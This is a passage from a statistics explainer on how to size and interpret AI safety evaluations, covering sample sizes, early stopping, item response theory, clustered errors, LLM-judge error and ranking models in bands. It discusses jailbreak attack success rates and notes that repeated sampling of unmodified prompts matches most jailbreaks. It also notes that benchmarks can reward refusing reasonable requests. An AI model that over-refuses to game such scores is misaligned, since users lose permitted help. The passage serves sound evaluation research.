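where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results on the same scenario. When ρ is zero, pairing saves nothing. When it is positive, the models tend to fail the same scenarios and the tester needs fewer of them. Kotawala compared the two formulas on 40 pairings of open models on question-answering benchmarks and found that the paired one needed fewer questions by a median factor of 2.15. To check the paired formula, he drew many samples of the recommended size from three of the pairings. McNemar's test detected the difference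 in about 80% to 83% of them, close to the 80% target.

Savings of that size are harder to get when failures are rare. Two models with failure rates of 2.5% and 7.5% can't have a correlation above about 0.56, because most of the worse model's failures must fall on scenarios that the better model passes. At that maximum, pairing reduces the requirement from 295 trials per model to about 150. Random sampling also lowers the correlation. If every scenario had the same failure rate and chance decided each result, ρ would be zero. Pairing is still worth doing, since it takes little effort and ensures that neither model gets a harder set of scenarios.

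Because of the same arithmetic, *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, does not rank systems within a language. It has about 26 test items per language. At a strict significance threshold of 0.01, two systems that disagree on a quarter of those items would need a gap of 34 percentage points to be told apart with 80% power. The gap can't exceed the share of items on which the systems disagree, which is 25 points here, so no result could reach 34.

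*Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing whether models treat groups fairly, increased its refusal test from 30 pairs of prompts to 50 because 30 could detect only obvious one-sidedness. Even with 50, the test can reliably detect a three-to-one imbalance only if the two prompts get different results in about 30 of the pairs. The analysis software reports any group of fewer than 25 pairs as an insufficient sample.

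Safety researchers can also plan their sample size in advance. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) compared chatbots with and without an added safety layer, using a preset minimum of 197 risky conversations per model. This was meant to give 80% power to detect a gap about as large as 45% versus 55%. By the paired formula, 197 conversations are enough only if the correlation between the two versions' results is about 0.5 or higher, which nobody could know before collecting the data.

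Repeating each scenario helps when most of the noise comes from the model's own randomness. Arnob (2026), in *LLM regression testing*, ran one small model repeatedly on 150 maths problems and estimated that the smallest reliably detectable change in accuracy was 8.15 points with one run per problem and 3.6 points with five. The extra runs make a comparison on those 150 problems more precise, but they don't measure how the model would do on new ones.

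### Why testers can't stop when the result looks significant

Checking results as they arrive and stopping once the p-value falls below 0.05 can save money on trials, but it produces too many false alarms. The p-value moves up and down as trials accumulate, so each check is another chance for it to be below 0.05. If a test has a 5% false alarm rate at any single check, the overall rate is about 14% with five evenly spaced checks and 19% with ten. With unlimited checks, a tester will eventually find a significant difference between two identical models.

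Extending a test after a disappointing result has a similar effect. Suppose a developer plans 299 trials to show that a failure rate is below 1%, sees one failure, and continues to 473 trials because one failure in 473 would also support the claim. Each figure in the table is correct if the number of trials is fixed in advance. But a model that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing at 299 trials and a further 2.6% chance of passing at 473. The developer's actual error rate is therefore 7.6%, and a third attempt would raise it again. Stopping at the first failure and giving up the claim does not raise the error rate.

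A valid approach is to schedule the checks in advance and divide the permitted 5% false-positive rate among them. The O'Brien–Fleming method, from clinical trials, assigns very little of it to the early checks. With five checks, the first requires a p-value below about 0.00001 and the last one below about 0.04. An overwhelming difference can end the test early, and the final check is nearly as sensitive as an ordinary test. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) combined this method with McNemar's test to look for biases that language models do not mention in their explanations. It found biases of 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points, with final samples of 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs.

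New models keep arriving on leaderboards, so there is no set point at which testers check the results for the last time. Statisticians have developed "anytime-valid" tests for such cases, and one version works like a bet. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets, at odds that would be fair if the models were equal, that the next disagreement will go against a particular model. If the models are equal, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the betting continues. The tester can therefore stop and declare a difference as soon as the stake reaches 20.

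On a benchmark of 12,032 questions, Kotawala found that an anytime-valid test, which allows checking the results at any point, needed 2.15 times as many questions as a fixed-size test. Four of the nine neighbouring pairs among the top ten models were too close to separate with 80% power under the fixed-size method. Under the anytime-valid method, a fifth pair was also too close, even though that pair's ordinary p-value was below 0.0001. For a safety test with a set budget, a few planned checks are usually better than an anytime-valid test.

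### AISI's optstop

A tester can also stop when the estimate is precise enough, whatever its value. Many evaluations repeat every test item the same number of times, even after the results for some items have become clear. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a software package that stops testing once the credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, is narrower than a chosen width.

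It does this at two levels. For each item, it updates an estimate after every repeat and stops repeating the item when the interval is narrow enough. For a model's results on a whole task, it fits a hierarchical model, which lets items have different success rates but pulls the estimates for poorly measured items towards the average. It stops the whole task when the interval for the average is narrow enough. A fallback rule ends sampling when the interval has almost stopped shrinking. If neither rule applies, the test runs to its full planned length. The items must be in random order, because a run of easy ones at the start would bias an early estimate.

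Pilditch tried the package on nine combinations of scoring method and performance level, each with about 200 items and 10 repeats, or 2,000 planned trials. The package ran in "shadow mode", recording where it would have stopped while every trial went ahead, so the shortened and full results could be compared on the same data. With a target width of 5 points, stopping early would have removed 57% to 97% of the trials. For pass-or-fail scoring, which most safety tests use, the range was 59% to 84%, with a lower maximum because a pass or a fail carries less information than a graded score.

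The shortened and full scores differed by an average of 0.6 points on a 100-point scale, and by 2.2 points at most. A stricter item-by-item comparison found the two results equivalent within a small margin in six of the nine settings. It was inconclusive in the other three, including two of the three settings with pass-or-fail scoring. The pooled results from all nine settings supported equivalence.

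The intervals were less dependable. In a separate simulation, intervals meant to contain the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. When the true rate was exactly 0% or 100%, they never contained it. A tester who uses optstop to save money cannot rely on its interval as a guarantee about a failure rate.

Rare events are the main difficulty for a safety test. The package has a safeguard that requires an interval five times narrower when the estimated success rate falls below 1%. In simulated data with a success rate of about 0.65%, the package stopped after 120 trials without the safeguard and estimated 2.7%. With it, the package continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. But the safeguard applies only when successes are rare, because the package was designed for tests of skill. If a safety test scores each safe response as a success, a model that fails 0.65% of the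 time has a success rate above 99%, so the safeguard adds no trials.

The model for pass-or-fail data restricts each item's rate to between 0.25% and 99.75%, so it can't support a claim that failures are rarer than 1 in 400. This is true even if a tester reverses the scoring so that the unsafe action counts as the success. The safeguard never activated in the nine main settings, which all used public tests of knowledge, mathematics or writing.

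AISI's *Optimal stopping*, a plain-language account of the package, acknowledges that the savings may also be smaller for tests designed with fewer trials. A test with 40 trials per model is far too small to reach a target width of 5 points, so it would rarely stop early because its estimates were precise enough.

### Can ten well-chosen prompts be enough?

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a paper with AISI co-authors, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) make the bolder claim that about ten well-chosen prompts, selected one at a time, can recover a model's score on several full safety benchmarks. They collected responses from 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 prompts in total.

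Item response theory comes from educational testing. It gives each test-taker an ability θ, and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. With AI models as the test-takers and safe responses as the correct answers, the probability of a safe response is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Once the researchers have estimated a and b for every prompt, an adaptive test can select the prompt that provides the most information about the model being tested, where information equals a² × P(1 − P). After each response, the test updates its estimate of θ and selects the next prompt. Exams that adjust their difficulty to the candidate work the same way.

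On three of the eight benchmarks, ten adaptive prompts estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random prompts. The adaptive prompts' ranking of models correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with the full ranking, using only 1% to 3% of the prompts. The advantage faded in longer tests. With 50 prompts, random selection estimated the score at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

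Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues got mixed results from a similar study of six benchmarks, *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026). On five of them, an adaptive test needed 6 to 78 prompts to reach a rank correlation of 0.9. On the sixth, SafetyBench, it had not reached that level after 3,000 prompts, while about 556 randomly chosen prompts were enough. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that both studies used, randomly chosen prompts ranked the models as well as adaptively chosen ones.

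These results are consistent with the sample-size formula, because an adaptive test combines the new model's ten responses with those of more than a hundred other models to thousands of prompts. The test assumes that the new model follows the same pattern as the others. If it does, a few responses are enough to place it roughly on a known scale.

A test that places models roughly right can still get the order of close neighbours wrong. Spagliardi and colleagues measured rank correlation on groups of ten models. In a group that size, a short test that swapped all five neighbouring pairs (first with second, third with fourth, and so on) would still have a correlation of 0.94 with the full ranking.

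The adaptive test is poorly suited to measuring rare failures. A prompt provides the most information when the model has about an even chance of failing it. Other things being equal, a prompt that the model fails 1% of the time provides about 25 times less, so the test avoids it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also removed prompts that every model passed or every model failed, since these can't distinguish between the models tested, but a later model could fail a prompt that all the current ones pass. They collected one response per prompt at temperature zero, so their data can't be used to estimate how often a model would fail the same prompt in repeated use.

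According to the paper, a shortened test shows only that fewer prompts can reproduce the full benchmark's results, not that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment. The paper recommends short tests for frequent checks during development, such as comparing successive versions of a model, where an approximate score is useful. But ten random prompts without a failure would only put the failure rate below 26%, by the same calculation as the rule of three. If a model failed dangerously on 1 prompt in 200, ten random prompts would have about a 5% chance of including one that triggered the failure.

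## What makes the true uncertainty larger than the simple formula says?

The intervals and sample sizes so far assume independent trials and a judge that makes no mistakes. Neither assumption is reliable, because testers often run each scenario several times and many use an AI model as the judge. Other faults, such as prompts that are not actually harmful, bias the measured rate, and widening the interval does not correct that bias.

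### Variation between scenarios and within them

Suppose a tester gets 40 trials by running 4 scenarios 10 times each. If the four happen to include one that the model nearly always fails, that scenario alone will add about 10 failures, while a different set of four might have produced none.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates this kind of chance from the randomness of the model's answers. He treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool. Each score is then the model's long-run average on that question plus noise. For a failure rate measured on m scenarios with K runs each, the variance (the square of the standard error) is

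Var = τ²/m + σ²/(mK)

Here τ² measures how much the failure rate varies from scenario to scenario, and σ² measures how much the result varies between runs of the same scenario. More runs per scenario shrink the σ² term towards zero, but only more scenarios reduce τ²/m.

In Miller's example, the rates for individual questions are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so τ² is 1/12 and σ² is 1/6. Asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and asking it four times cuts it by half. Repeats can never cut it by more than two-thirds.

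### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between scenarios:

ρ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The correlation ρ between runs of the same scenario is 0 if every scenario has the same failure rate, and 1 if the model always fails in some scenarios and never in the others. If the average failure rate is p and a scenario has just produced a failure, the next run of that scenario fails with probability p + ρ(1 − p). With p at 10% and ρ at 0.5, that is 55%. A tester who runs every scenario at least twice can therefore estimate ρ from how often failures repeat.

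For trials scored as failure or not, τ² + σ² equals p(1 − p), and the variance becomes

Var = p(1 − p)/(mK) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

The first part is the simple formula for mK independent trials. The part in brackets is the design effect, the factor by which correlation inflates the variance. Dividing mK by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

With 4 scenarios, 10 runs each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 40 trials give about as much information as 7 independent ones. For model D, with 4 failures in 40, the standard error rises from 4.7 to 11.1 percentage points. Using 7.3 trials instead of 40 in the Wilson formula widens D's interval from 4.0%–23.1% to 1.4%–46.2%. Model E, the only one of the five with a distinguishable result, would no longer have one, because its 30% failure share would equal about 2 failures in 7 trials, and Fisher's p-value for 2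 in 7 against 0 in 7 is 0.46.

| How the tester gets 40 trials | Effective sample size, ρ = 0.1 | Effective sample size, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 scenarios, 1 run each | 40 | 40 |
| 20 scenarios, 2 runs each | 36 | 27 |
| 10 scenarios, 4 runs each | 31 | 16 |
| 4 scenarios, 10 runs each | 21 | 7 |
| 1 scenario, 40 runs | 8 | 2 |

The effective sample size can't exceed m/ρ, however many times the tester repeats the scenarios. For four scenarios at ρ = 0.5, that limit is 8. AISI's supply-chain test was much less affected because it used 90 scenarios, with five runs of each. At the same ρ, its roughly 450 runs per model would give an effective sample size of about 150.

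### When to add scenarios and when to add repeats

For a fixed number of trials, a new scenario is always at least as informative as a repeat. But somebody has to write and check it. If building one scenario costs as much as c runs, the number of runs per scenario that gives the smallest variance for the money is

K = √( c(1 − ρ)/ρ )

If writing a scenario costs as much as 25 runs, the best choice is 5 runs per scenario at ρ = 0.5 and 15 at ρ = 0.1. If scenarios cost almost nothing to write, one run per scenario is best, apart from a few repeats to estimate ρ.

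Repeats are also the right choice when the question concerns only the scenarios in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on all the items the benchmark could have included. For a fixed set of scenarios, the τ²/m term drops out. In the example of 4 scenarios with 10 runs each, the simple formula gives a standard error of 4.7 points, but the correct figure is 3.4 points for those four scenarios and 11.1 points for the wider pool.

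### Clustered standard errors

A tester can also calculate the uncertainty directly from the results, without first estimating ρ, by using the clustered standard error, which Miller brought from the social sciences to language-model testing. The tester scores each failure as 1 and each safe trial as 0, then subtracts the overall average from every score. Next, the tester adds up these deviations within each scenario and squares each total. Finally, the tester adds the squares, takes the square root of the sum, and divides by the number of trials.

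Suppose all four of D's failures came from one of four scenarios. The overall average is 0.1, so that scenario's total deviation is 4 − 1 = 3, and each of the others has a total of −1. The squares add up to 12, and √12/40 gives a standard error of 8.7 points. But if each scenario had one failure, every total would be zero, and so would the standard error. With so few scenarios, the formula can be as misleading as the Wald interval is when there are no failures, and it needs dozens of scenarios to be reliable.

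Miller applied the method to Anthropic models on three public benchmarks with related questions. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the simple one. That is a design effect of about 9, so the questions gave as much information as roughly 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. The correction varies too much between tests to use one standard allowance for all of them.

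*evalci* (2026), a software library for Miller's methods, attributes the threefold ratio to sampling the same item repeatedly, but in Miller's data the ratio came from different questions about the same passage. Repeated runs of one scenario could have a larger or smaller effect, depending on ρ and K.

Clusters also arise when testers generate many prompts from a few originals. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, turned 200 HarmBench prompts into 216,486 prompts in 60 languages by translating them and swapping key phrases. If results for prompts with the same origin had a correlation of just 0.05, 216,486 trials would be worth about 3,900 independent ones. The researchers kept all descendants of an original prompt on the same side of the split between training and test data, which guards against the related problem of testing on variants of training prompts.

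Comparing two models scenario by scenario does not solve the problem, because four scenarios give only four differences in failure share. Even if one model does worse in all four, a test that treats the direction of each difference as a coin toss gives a p-value of 0.125, however many times the tester ran each scenario.

### Hierarchical models

Clustered errors correct the interval around an average, but they don't improve the estimates for individual scenarios. Hierarchical models do both. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents AISI's software for fitting them. The model assumes that the scenarios' failure rates come from a shared distribution, and estimates that distribution's centre and spread from all the data. As in Pilditch's optstop, it pulls the estimates for poorly measured scenarios towards the average, which is called partial pooling.

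In the simplest version, the weight on a scenario's own result is Kρ/(1 + (K − 1)ρ), and the rest goes to the overall average. If a scenario fails 3 of 10 runs and the average failure rate is 10%, then ρ = 0.5 gives a weight of 0.91 and an estimate of 28%. At ρ = 0.1, scenarios differ less, so more of the excess over the average is probably luck, and the estimate falls to 21%.

Luettgau and colleagues tried the software on tests of skill. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. A plain average over all the answers would be about 78%, close to the reasoning score because there were about five times as many reasoning questions, and its 95% margin would be less than one point. The hierarchical model put the overall score midway between the two subjects, with an interval that covered both subjects' intervals. The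 wider interval is far more realistic if the score is meant to predict performance on a third subject, because it is hard to estimate from two subjects how much scores vary between subjects.

Within each subject, Luettgau and colleagues report 95% intervals of 44% to 49% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning, which are close to what the ordinary binomial formula gives. They say conventional error bars are much narrower, but the bars they use for comparison extend only one standard error on each side.

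Their other dataset resembles a safety test more closely. It has 11,650 runs of four models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with about 10 runs per task and model. On most tasks, a model either succeeded every time or failed every time, so ρ was high and repeat runs added little information. Luettgau and colleagues found that a beta-binomial model, in which each task has its own success rate drawn from a Beta distribution, fitted the data better than an ordinary binomial model. Similarly, roughly three-quarters or more of Larsen's harmful prompts received the same label in all 20 runs.

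A drawback of hierarchical models in small tests is that the prior influences the result. In the coding and reasoning example, the prior for the spread between subjects gave more weight to values far below the real spread. Thousands of answers were enough to outweigh it. With 40 trials on four scenarios, a prior like that could make the scenarios look alike and the interval too narrow.

Luettgau and colleagues also propose treating two models as equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is unreliable in small tests, where a wide interval can contain the narrow interval of a model with a quite different failure rate.

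*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a later comparison by the same project, found that methods which ignore the grouping of trials can produce false differences between models. The hierarchical model's estimates of how much extra reasoning helped an agent were also four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of trials. This stability doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because a strong prior also keeps estimates stable. Keller and colleagues separately tested a similar class of statistical models on simulated data, where the true answer is known, and on results from 22 commercial AI models on three benchmarks. They found that these methods correctly estimated accuracy on the wider pool of items and measured the uncertainty more efficiently than simpler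 methods.

### What judge error does to a failure count

A judge can flag a safe trial as a failure or miss a real one. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe trials that it flags, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that it catches. If the true failure rate is α, then, as Chouldechova and colleagues set out, the expected observed share is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

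A judge that wrongly flags 2% of safe trials adds an average of 0.8 false failures to every 40 safe trials. A model that never fails would still have at least one recorded failure in 55% of such tests. It would therefore look like model B or worse more often than like model A.

False positives distort the measured failure rate most when real failures are rare. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of failures but also flags 2% of safe trials. The measured failure rate averages 2.9%, and about two-thirds of the recorded failures are false positives. A person can quickly remove most of these by reading every flagged trial, since few trials are flagged. Finding the failures the judge missed takes more work, because they are among the many trials it passed.

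### Correcting for known error rates

Solving the formula for α gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

α = (observed share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, model D's 10% becomes 0.08/0.88, or 9.1%. Applying the same correction to both ends of its Wilson interval widens it from 4.0%–23.1% to 2.3%–24.0%. Model B's 2.5% becomes 0.6%, and the lower end of its interval drops to zero.

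The correction divides the interval's width by TPR − FPR, which makes the interval 14% wider for this judge. For a judge with a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 10%, the interval becomes 67% wider, and the tester needs 2.8 times as many trials to get back to the original width.

This assumes that the tester knows the judge's error rates exactly, but they are estimates too. If people check 100 safe trials and find that the judge wrongly flagged 2, the Wilson interval for the FPR runs from 0.6% to 7.0%. The variance of the corrected rate is then approximately

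[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ ] / (TPR − FPR)²

where p is the observed share, n is the number of trials, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of safe and unsafe responses that people checked. For D, with 100 of each, the standard error is 5.6 points instead of 4.7. In a test of 1,000 trials it would be 1.8 points instead of 0.9. Most of that would come from uncertainty about the judge, so checking more labels would help more than running more trials.

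*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, software that corrects small-sample results by another method, prediction-powered inference. The tester takes the judge's failure rate on all the trials and adjusts it by the average gap between human and judge labels on a random sample from the same test. Suppose the judge flags 10% of 400 trials. On another 100 trials it flags 10, and people find that 3 of those were safe and that it missed no failures. The estimate is 10% − 3% = 7%, with a standard error of about 2.3 points. The 100 human labels alone would give a standard error of 2.6 points, so the gain here is small, but the tester doesn't have to assume that the judge's error rates measured elsewhere still apply.

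### How often judges disagree on adversarial outputs

That assumption is risky in safety testing, because a new attack can produce responses unlike any the judge's developers checked. Beyer and colleagues ran two widely used judge models on 5,269,564 responses from attacked models. The gap between the judges varied with the attack and the model, by up to 25% for specific attacks and up to 24% across models. It differed considerably even among four variants of the same Mistral model.

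These figures measure disagreement between judges, not error against human labels. But if 25% means percentage points of attack success rate, two judges must have disagreed on at least a quarter of the responses to some attack. Under a single definition of failure, at least one of them must then have mislabelled at least an eighth of all the responses to that attack. That error rate is much larger than the differences between models A, B, C and D.

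Beyer and colleagues recommend that researchers check about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence. That is enough to catch a judge that fails badly, but too few to correct a low failure rate precisely, as the FPR interval above shows.

Human labels are also an imperfect standard. Neuwinger and colleagues asked safety experts to review prompts that AI judges had already approved. The experts agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports on simulations of how to divide a fixed budget for human ratings. Reliable comparisons that reflect the full range of opinion usually needed more than ten raters per item, rather than the typical three to five. If only the majority vote mattered, rating more items with a few raters each worked better. Choosing between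 more items and more raters per item involves the same trade-off as choosing between more scenarios and more repeats.

A judge with the same error rates for every model makes the gaps between models look smaller but, on average, keeps them in the right order. The order can change when error rates differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. For one model, the judge catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of safe responses. For the other, the figures are 90% and 30%. The measured attack success rates therefore average 46% and 60%. With about 200 trials per model, a tester would have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between two equally safe models, and more trials would make that mistake more likely.

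In one study, judges often mistook a particular kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. Attacks that add strings of nonsense characters may also lead a model to produce confused text that judges mistakenly flag as harmful.

### Attack success rates that measure different things

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many attack success rates are not comparable, even with a perfect judge and unlimited trials. They say a valid comparison requires underlying rates that it makes sense to compare and a test that measures those rates. As an analogy, they say no doctor would judge a new treatment by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate.

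The comparison between one response per prompt and the best of 392 fails the first condition. To find out how much repetition alone can achieve, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified prompts to a Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the prompts, at least one of the 50 responses complied. An earlier study of 17 jailbreaks, which also allowed about 50 attempts per prompt, had reported success rates of 88% for the best jailbreak on that model and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but repeating the unmodified prompts did about as well as the best jailbreak and better than most.

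The second condition fails when the prompts don't represent the harm the test is meant to measure. The same 160 prompts, meant to break AI companies' usage policies, succeeded 31% to 52% of the time without any jailbreak, depending on the model. Some were ordinary questions, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of the ten prompts about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. On prompts like these, a model that refuses reasonable requests gets a better safety score.

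Small technical choices also add uncertainty. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one Llama 3.1 model under several reasonable set-ups, varying the formatting of the conversation, the numerical precision and the characters that the attack could use. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% when they left out the system message (the standing instructions that come before the user's prompt). Most jailbreak datasets have only 100 to 500 prompts. At a success rate of 78%, the margin of error is about 8 points with 100 prompts and 4 points with 500, so the choice of set-up can change the result as much as chance does, or more. Researchers also often use only part of a dataset without documenting which prompts they chose, which makes their tests harder to repeat exactly.

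Beyer and colleagues also acknowledge arguments against their own position. Small datasets keep research affordable and can reveal large effects, and image generation improved rapidly despite flawed standard metrics. Chouldechova and colleagues make an exception for tests meant only to find out whether a dangerous response is possible, because one example is enough to show that it is. These are good reasons to keep running small tests, but not to rank models whose scores differ by less than the effect of a formatting choice.

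### What a wider interval can and cannot express

An interval can include a source of variation only if that source varied within the test. It can include variation between scenarios and between repeated runs, provided that the tester uses the right formula. It can also include variation from technical set-up if the tester runs the same scenarios under, say, five reasonable set-ups and adds set-up as another level in a hierarchical model, which will widen the interval. Results from only one set-up contain no information about how much the choice of set-up matters.

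A fault that affects every trial in the same way moves the whole interval without widening it. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Olmo 3.1, an open model, complied with none of the 200 original HarmBench prompts in English, which gives a Wilson interval of 0% to 1.9%. On translated versions of the prompts, the average attack success rate was 13.7%. More English prompts would have narrowed the interval without bringing it closer to the rate in other languages.

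When a tester knows roughly how large a bias could be, the best option is to report the result under several assumptions. For example, if the judge's TPR is 90% and its FPR could be anywhere from 0.6% to 7.0%, model D's corrected failure rate would range from 10.5% at the lowest FPR to 3.6% at the highest, before allowing for chance in the trials.

Some differences can't be corrected this way. Suppose an attack succeeds in 10% of single attempts. If the rate is the same for every prompt, 50 attempts will produce at least one success on more than 99% of prompts. If the attack always succeeds on a tenth of the prompts and never on the rest, the figure stays at 10%. The single-attempt average therefore can't be converted into a rate for 50 attempts. To compare it with a published best-of-50 figure, a researcher needs the separate result of each attempt or has to rerun the test.

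## When should results be reported as bands instead of ranks?

A ranking implies an order for every pair of models, so it is justified only if the test separated all or nearly all of those pairs. If the test did not separate neighbouring models, the report should group them in bands and also give each model's count. Most tests with a few dozen trials per model, and many with a few hundred, do not separate neighbouring models.

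### Why ranks are less stable than rates

Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) examined published comparisons of schools and hospitals in *League Tables and Their Limitations*. They argued that ranks are especially sensitive to chance and that a published ranking should include an interval for each rank. These intervals are often wide and may identify only a few institutions as near the top or bottom.

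A model's rank depends on chance variation in its own results and in those of every model near it. Suppose 20 models have true failure rates spaced half a point apart, from 5% to 14.5%, and each gets 400 trials. For a model in the middle, the standard error is about 1.5 points. That is fairly precise for estimating its failure rate, but it equals the gap between the model and its third neighbour up or down the table. Adding 20 more models in the same range would leave the original estimates just as precise but make the ranks about twice as uncertain.

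More trials don't always make a ranking more reliable. If two models have exactly the same failure rate, a larger test estimates that rate more precisely, but each model is still equally likely to come first.

### Ten comparisons in one table

A table of five models contains ten pairs. If all five were equally safe and the tester compared every pair at the 5% level, the chance of finding at least one false difference would be about 29%, or somewhat less with a strict test such as Fisher's. Correcting for multiple comparisons brings that chance back to 5%.

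The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 0.05 by the number of tests and uses the result as the threshold for all of them. Holm's method, from 1979, gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on. The tester stops at the first p-value above its threshold and counts that pair and all later ones as not separated.

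| Pair | Fisher's p-value | Holm's threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and E | 0.0002 | 0.0050 | Separated |
| B and E | 0.0015 | 0.0056 | Separated |
| C and E | 0.020 | 0.0063 | Not separated |
| D and E | 0.048 | Not reached | Not separated |

The other six pairs have even higher p-values, so only two of the ten pairs are separated, although four had p-values below 0.05. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, a looser correction that limits the expected share of false claims among the reported differences, separates the same two pairs.

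### Confidence sets for ranks

Mogstad, Romano, Shaikh and Wilhelm turned comparisons like these into ranges for the ranks in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighbourhoods and Academic Achievement across Countries*. They define a rank as one plus the number of competitors that are truly better. Their method, adapted to failure rates, has four steps.

1. Compute an interval for the difference in failure rate between each pair of models.
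2. Widen the intervals until there is a 95% chance that all of them are right at once.
3. For each model, count the others that are clearly safer and the others that are clearly less safe, which means that the whole interval for the difference lies on one side of zero.
4. The model's possible ranks run from one plus the number that are clearly safer to the total number of models minus the number that are clearly less safe.

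If every interval contains its true value, no model has been wrongly counted as better or worse than another, so every true rank falls within its range. When counts are small, Fisher's test and Holm's correction can replace the intervals in the first two steps.

| Model | Failures in 40 trials | Letters | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | a | 1 to 4 |
| B | 1 | a | 1 to 4 |
| C | 3 | a, b | 1 to 5 |
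| D | 4 | a, b | 1 to 5 |
| E | 12 | b | 3 to 5 |

The test shows that neither A nor B is the worst of the five and that E is not among the best two, which is far less than the naive ranking of 1 to 5 implied.

A tester who cares about only one model can get a narrower band. Mogstad and colleagues distinguish a confidence set for one chosen model's rank from sets that must hold for all models at once. For E alone there are four comparisons instead of ten, and Holm's thresholds run from 0.0125 to 0.05. All four of E's p-values fall below their thresholds, so its confidence set contains only rank 5. This works only if the tester chose E before seeing the results, for example because E was up for release. A tester who chose E because it had the most failures still needs to correct for all ten comparisons.

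The seemingly easier method of resampling the trials many times and recording each model's rank can't show how uncertain model A's rank is, because A has no failures to resample. A would finish first or joint first with no failures in every resample, so the analyst would conclude that its rank is certain.

Mogstad and colleagues applied their method to real rankings and found that conclusions about which countries did best and worst in international school tests held up fairly well. A ranking of the 50 most populous US commuting zones by children's chances of moving up the income scale was also informative, but much less so when they included every commuting zone or moved to smaller areas, with more places to rank and less data on each.

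### "Not separated" does not carry over

In the five-model example, B is separated from E, but C is not separated from either. These results are consistent because "not separated" means only that the evidence for a difference fell short, not that the models are equal. Two gaps that are each too small to detect can add up to one that is large enough.

C and D therefore belong with A and B and also with E. Statisticians show this with letters, as in the table above. Two models share a letter if the test did not find a difference between them, and a model may have more than one letter. Splitting the table into two non-overlapping groups would put C and D on one side or the other and suggest a difference that the test did not find.

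Chains like this can appear even when results seem to form clear clusters. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports success rates on AISI's hardest set of hacking tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The article says that GPT-5.5 "edged out" Mythos Preview, but that the gap is within the margin of error. All four percentages are consistent with 105 runs per model. If that number is right and the runs were independent, Holm's method separates GPT-5.5 from both of the lower models, and Mythos Preview from Opus 4.7. It would not separate Mythos Preview from GPT-5.4, despite a gap of 16 points (p = 0.02 against a threshold of 0.017). The letters would be a for GPT-5.5, a and b for Mythos Preview, b and c for GPT-5.4, and c for Opus 4.7.

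### Intervals, groups and grades

People use "band" to mean three different things. The first is the interval for a single model, which gives a range of plausible failure rates and doesn't depend on which other models were tested. The second is a group formed by tests, like the letters above, which shows which models the data can order. These groups can change when a model is added, because a sixth model raises the number of pairs from 10 to 15 and lowers Holm's first threshold from 0.005 to 0.0033. The third is a fixed grade, a range set in advance that shows whether a model meets a standard.

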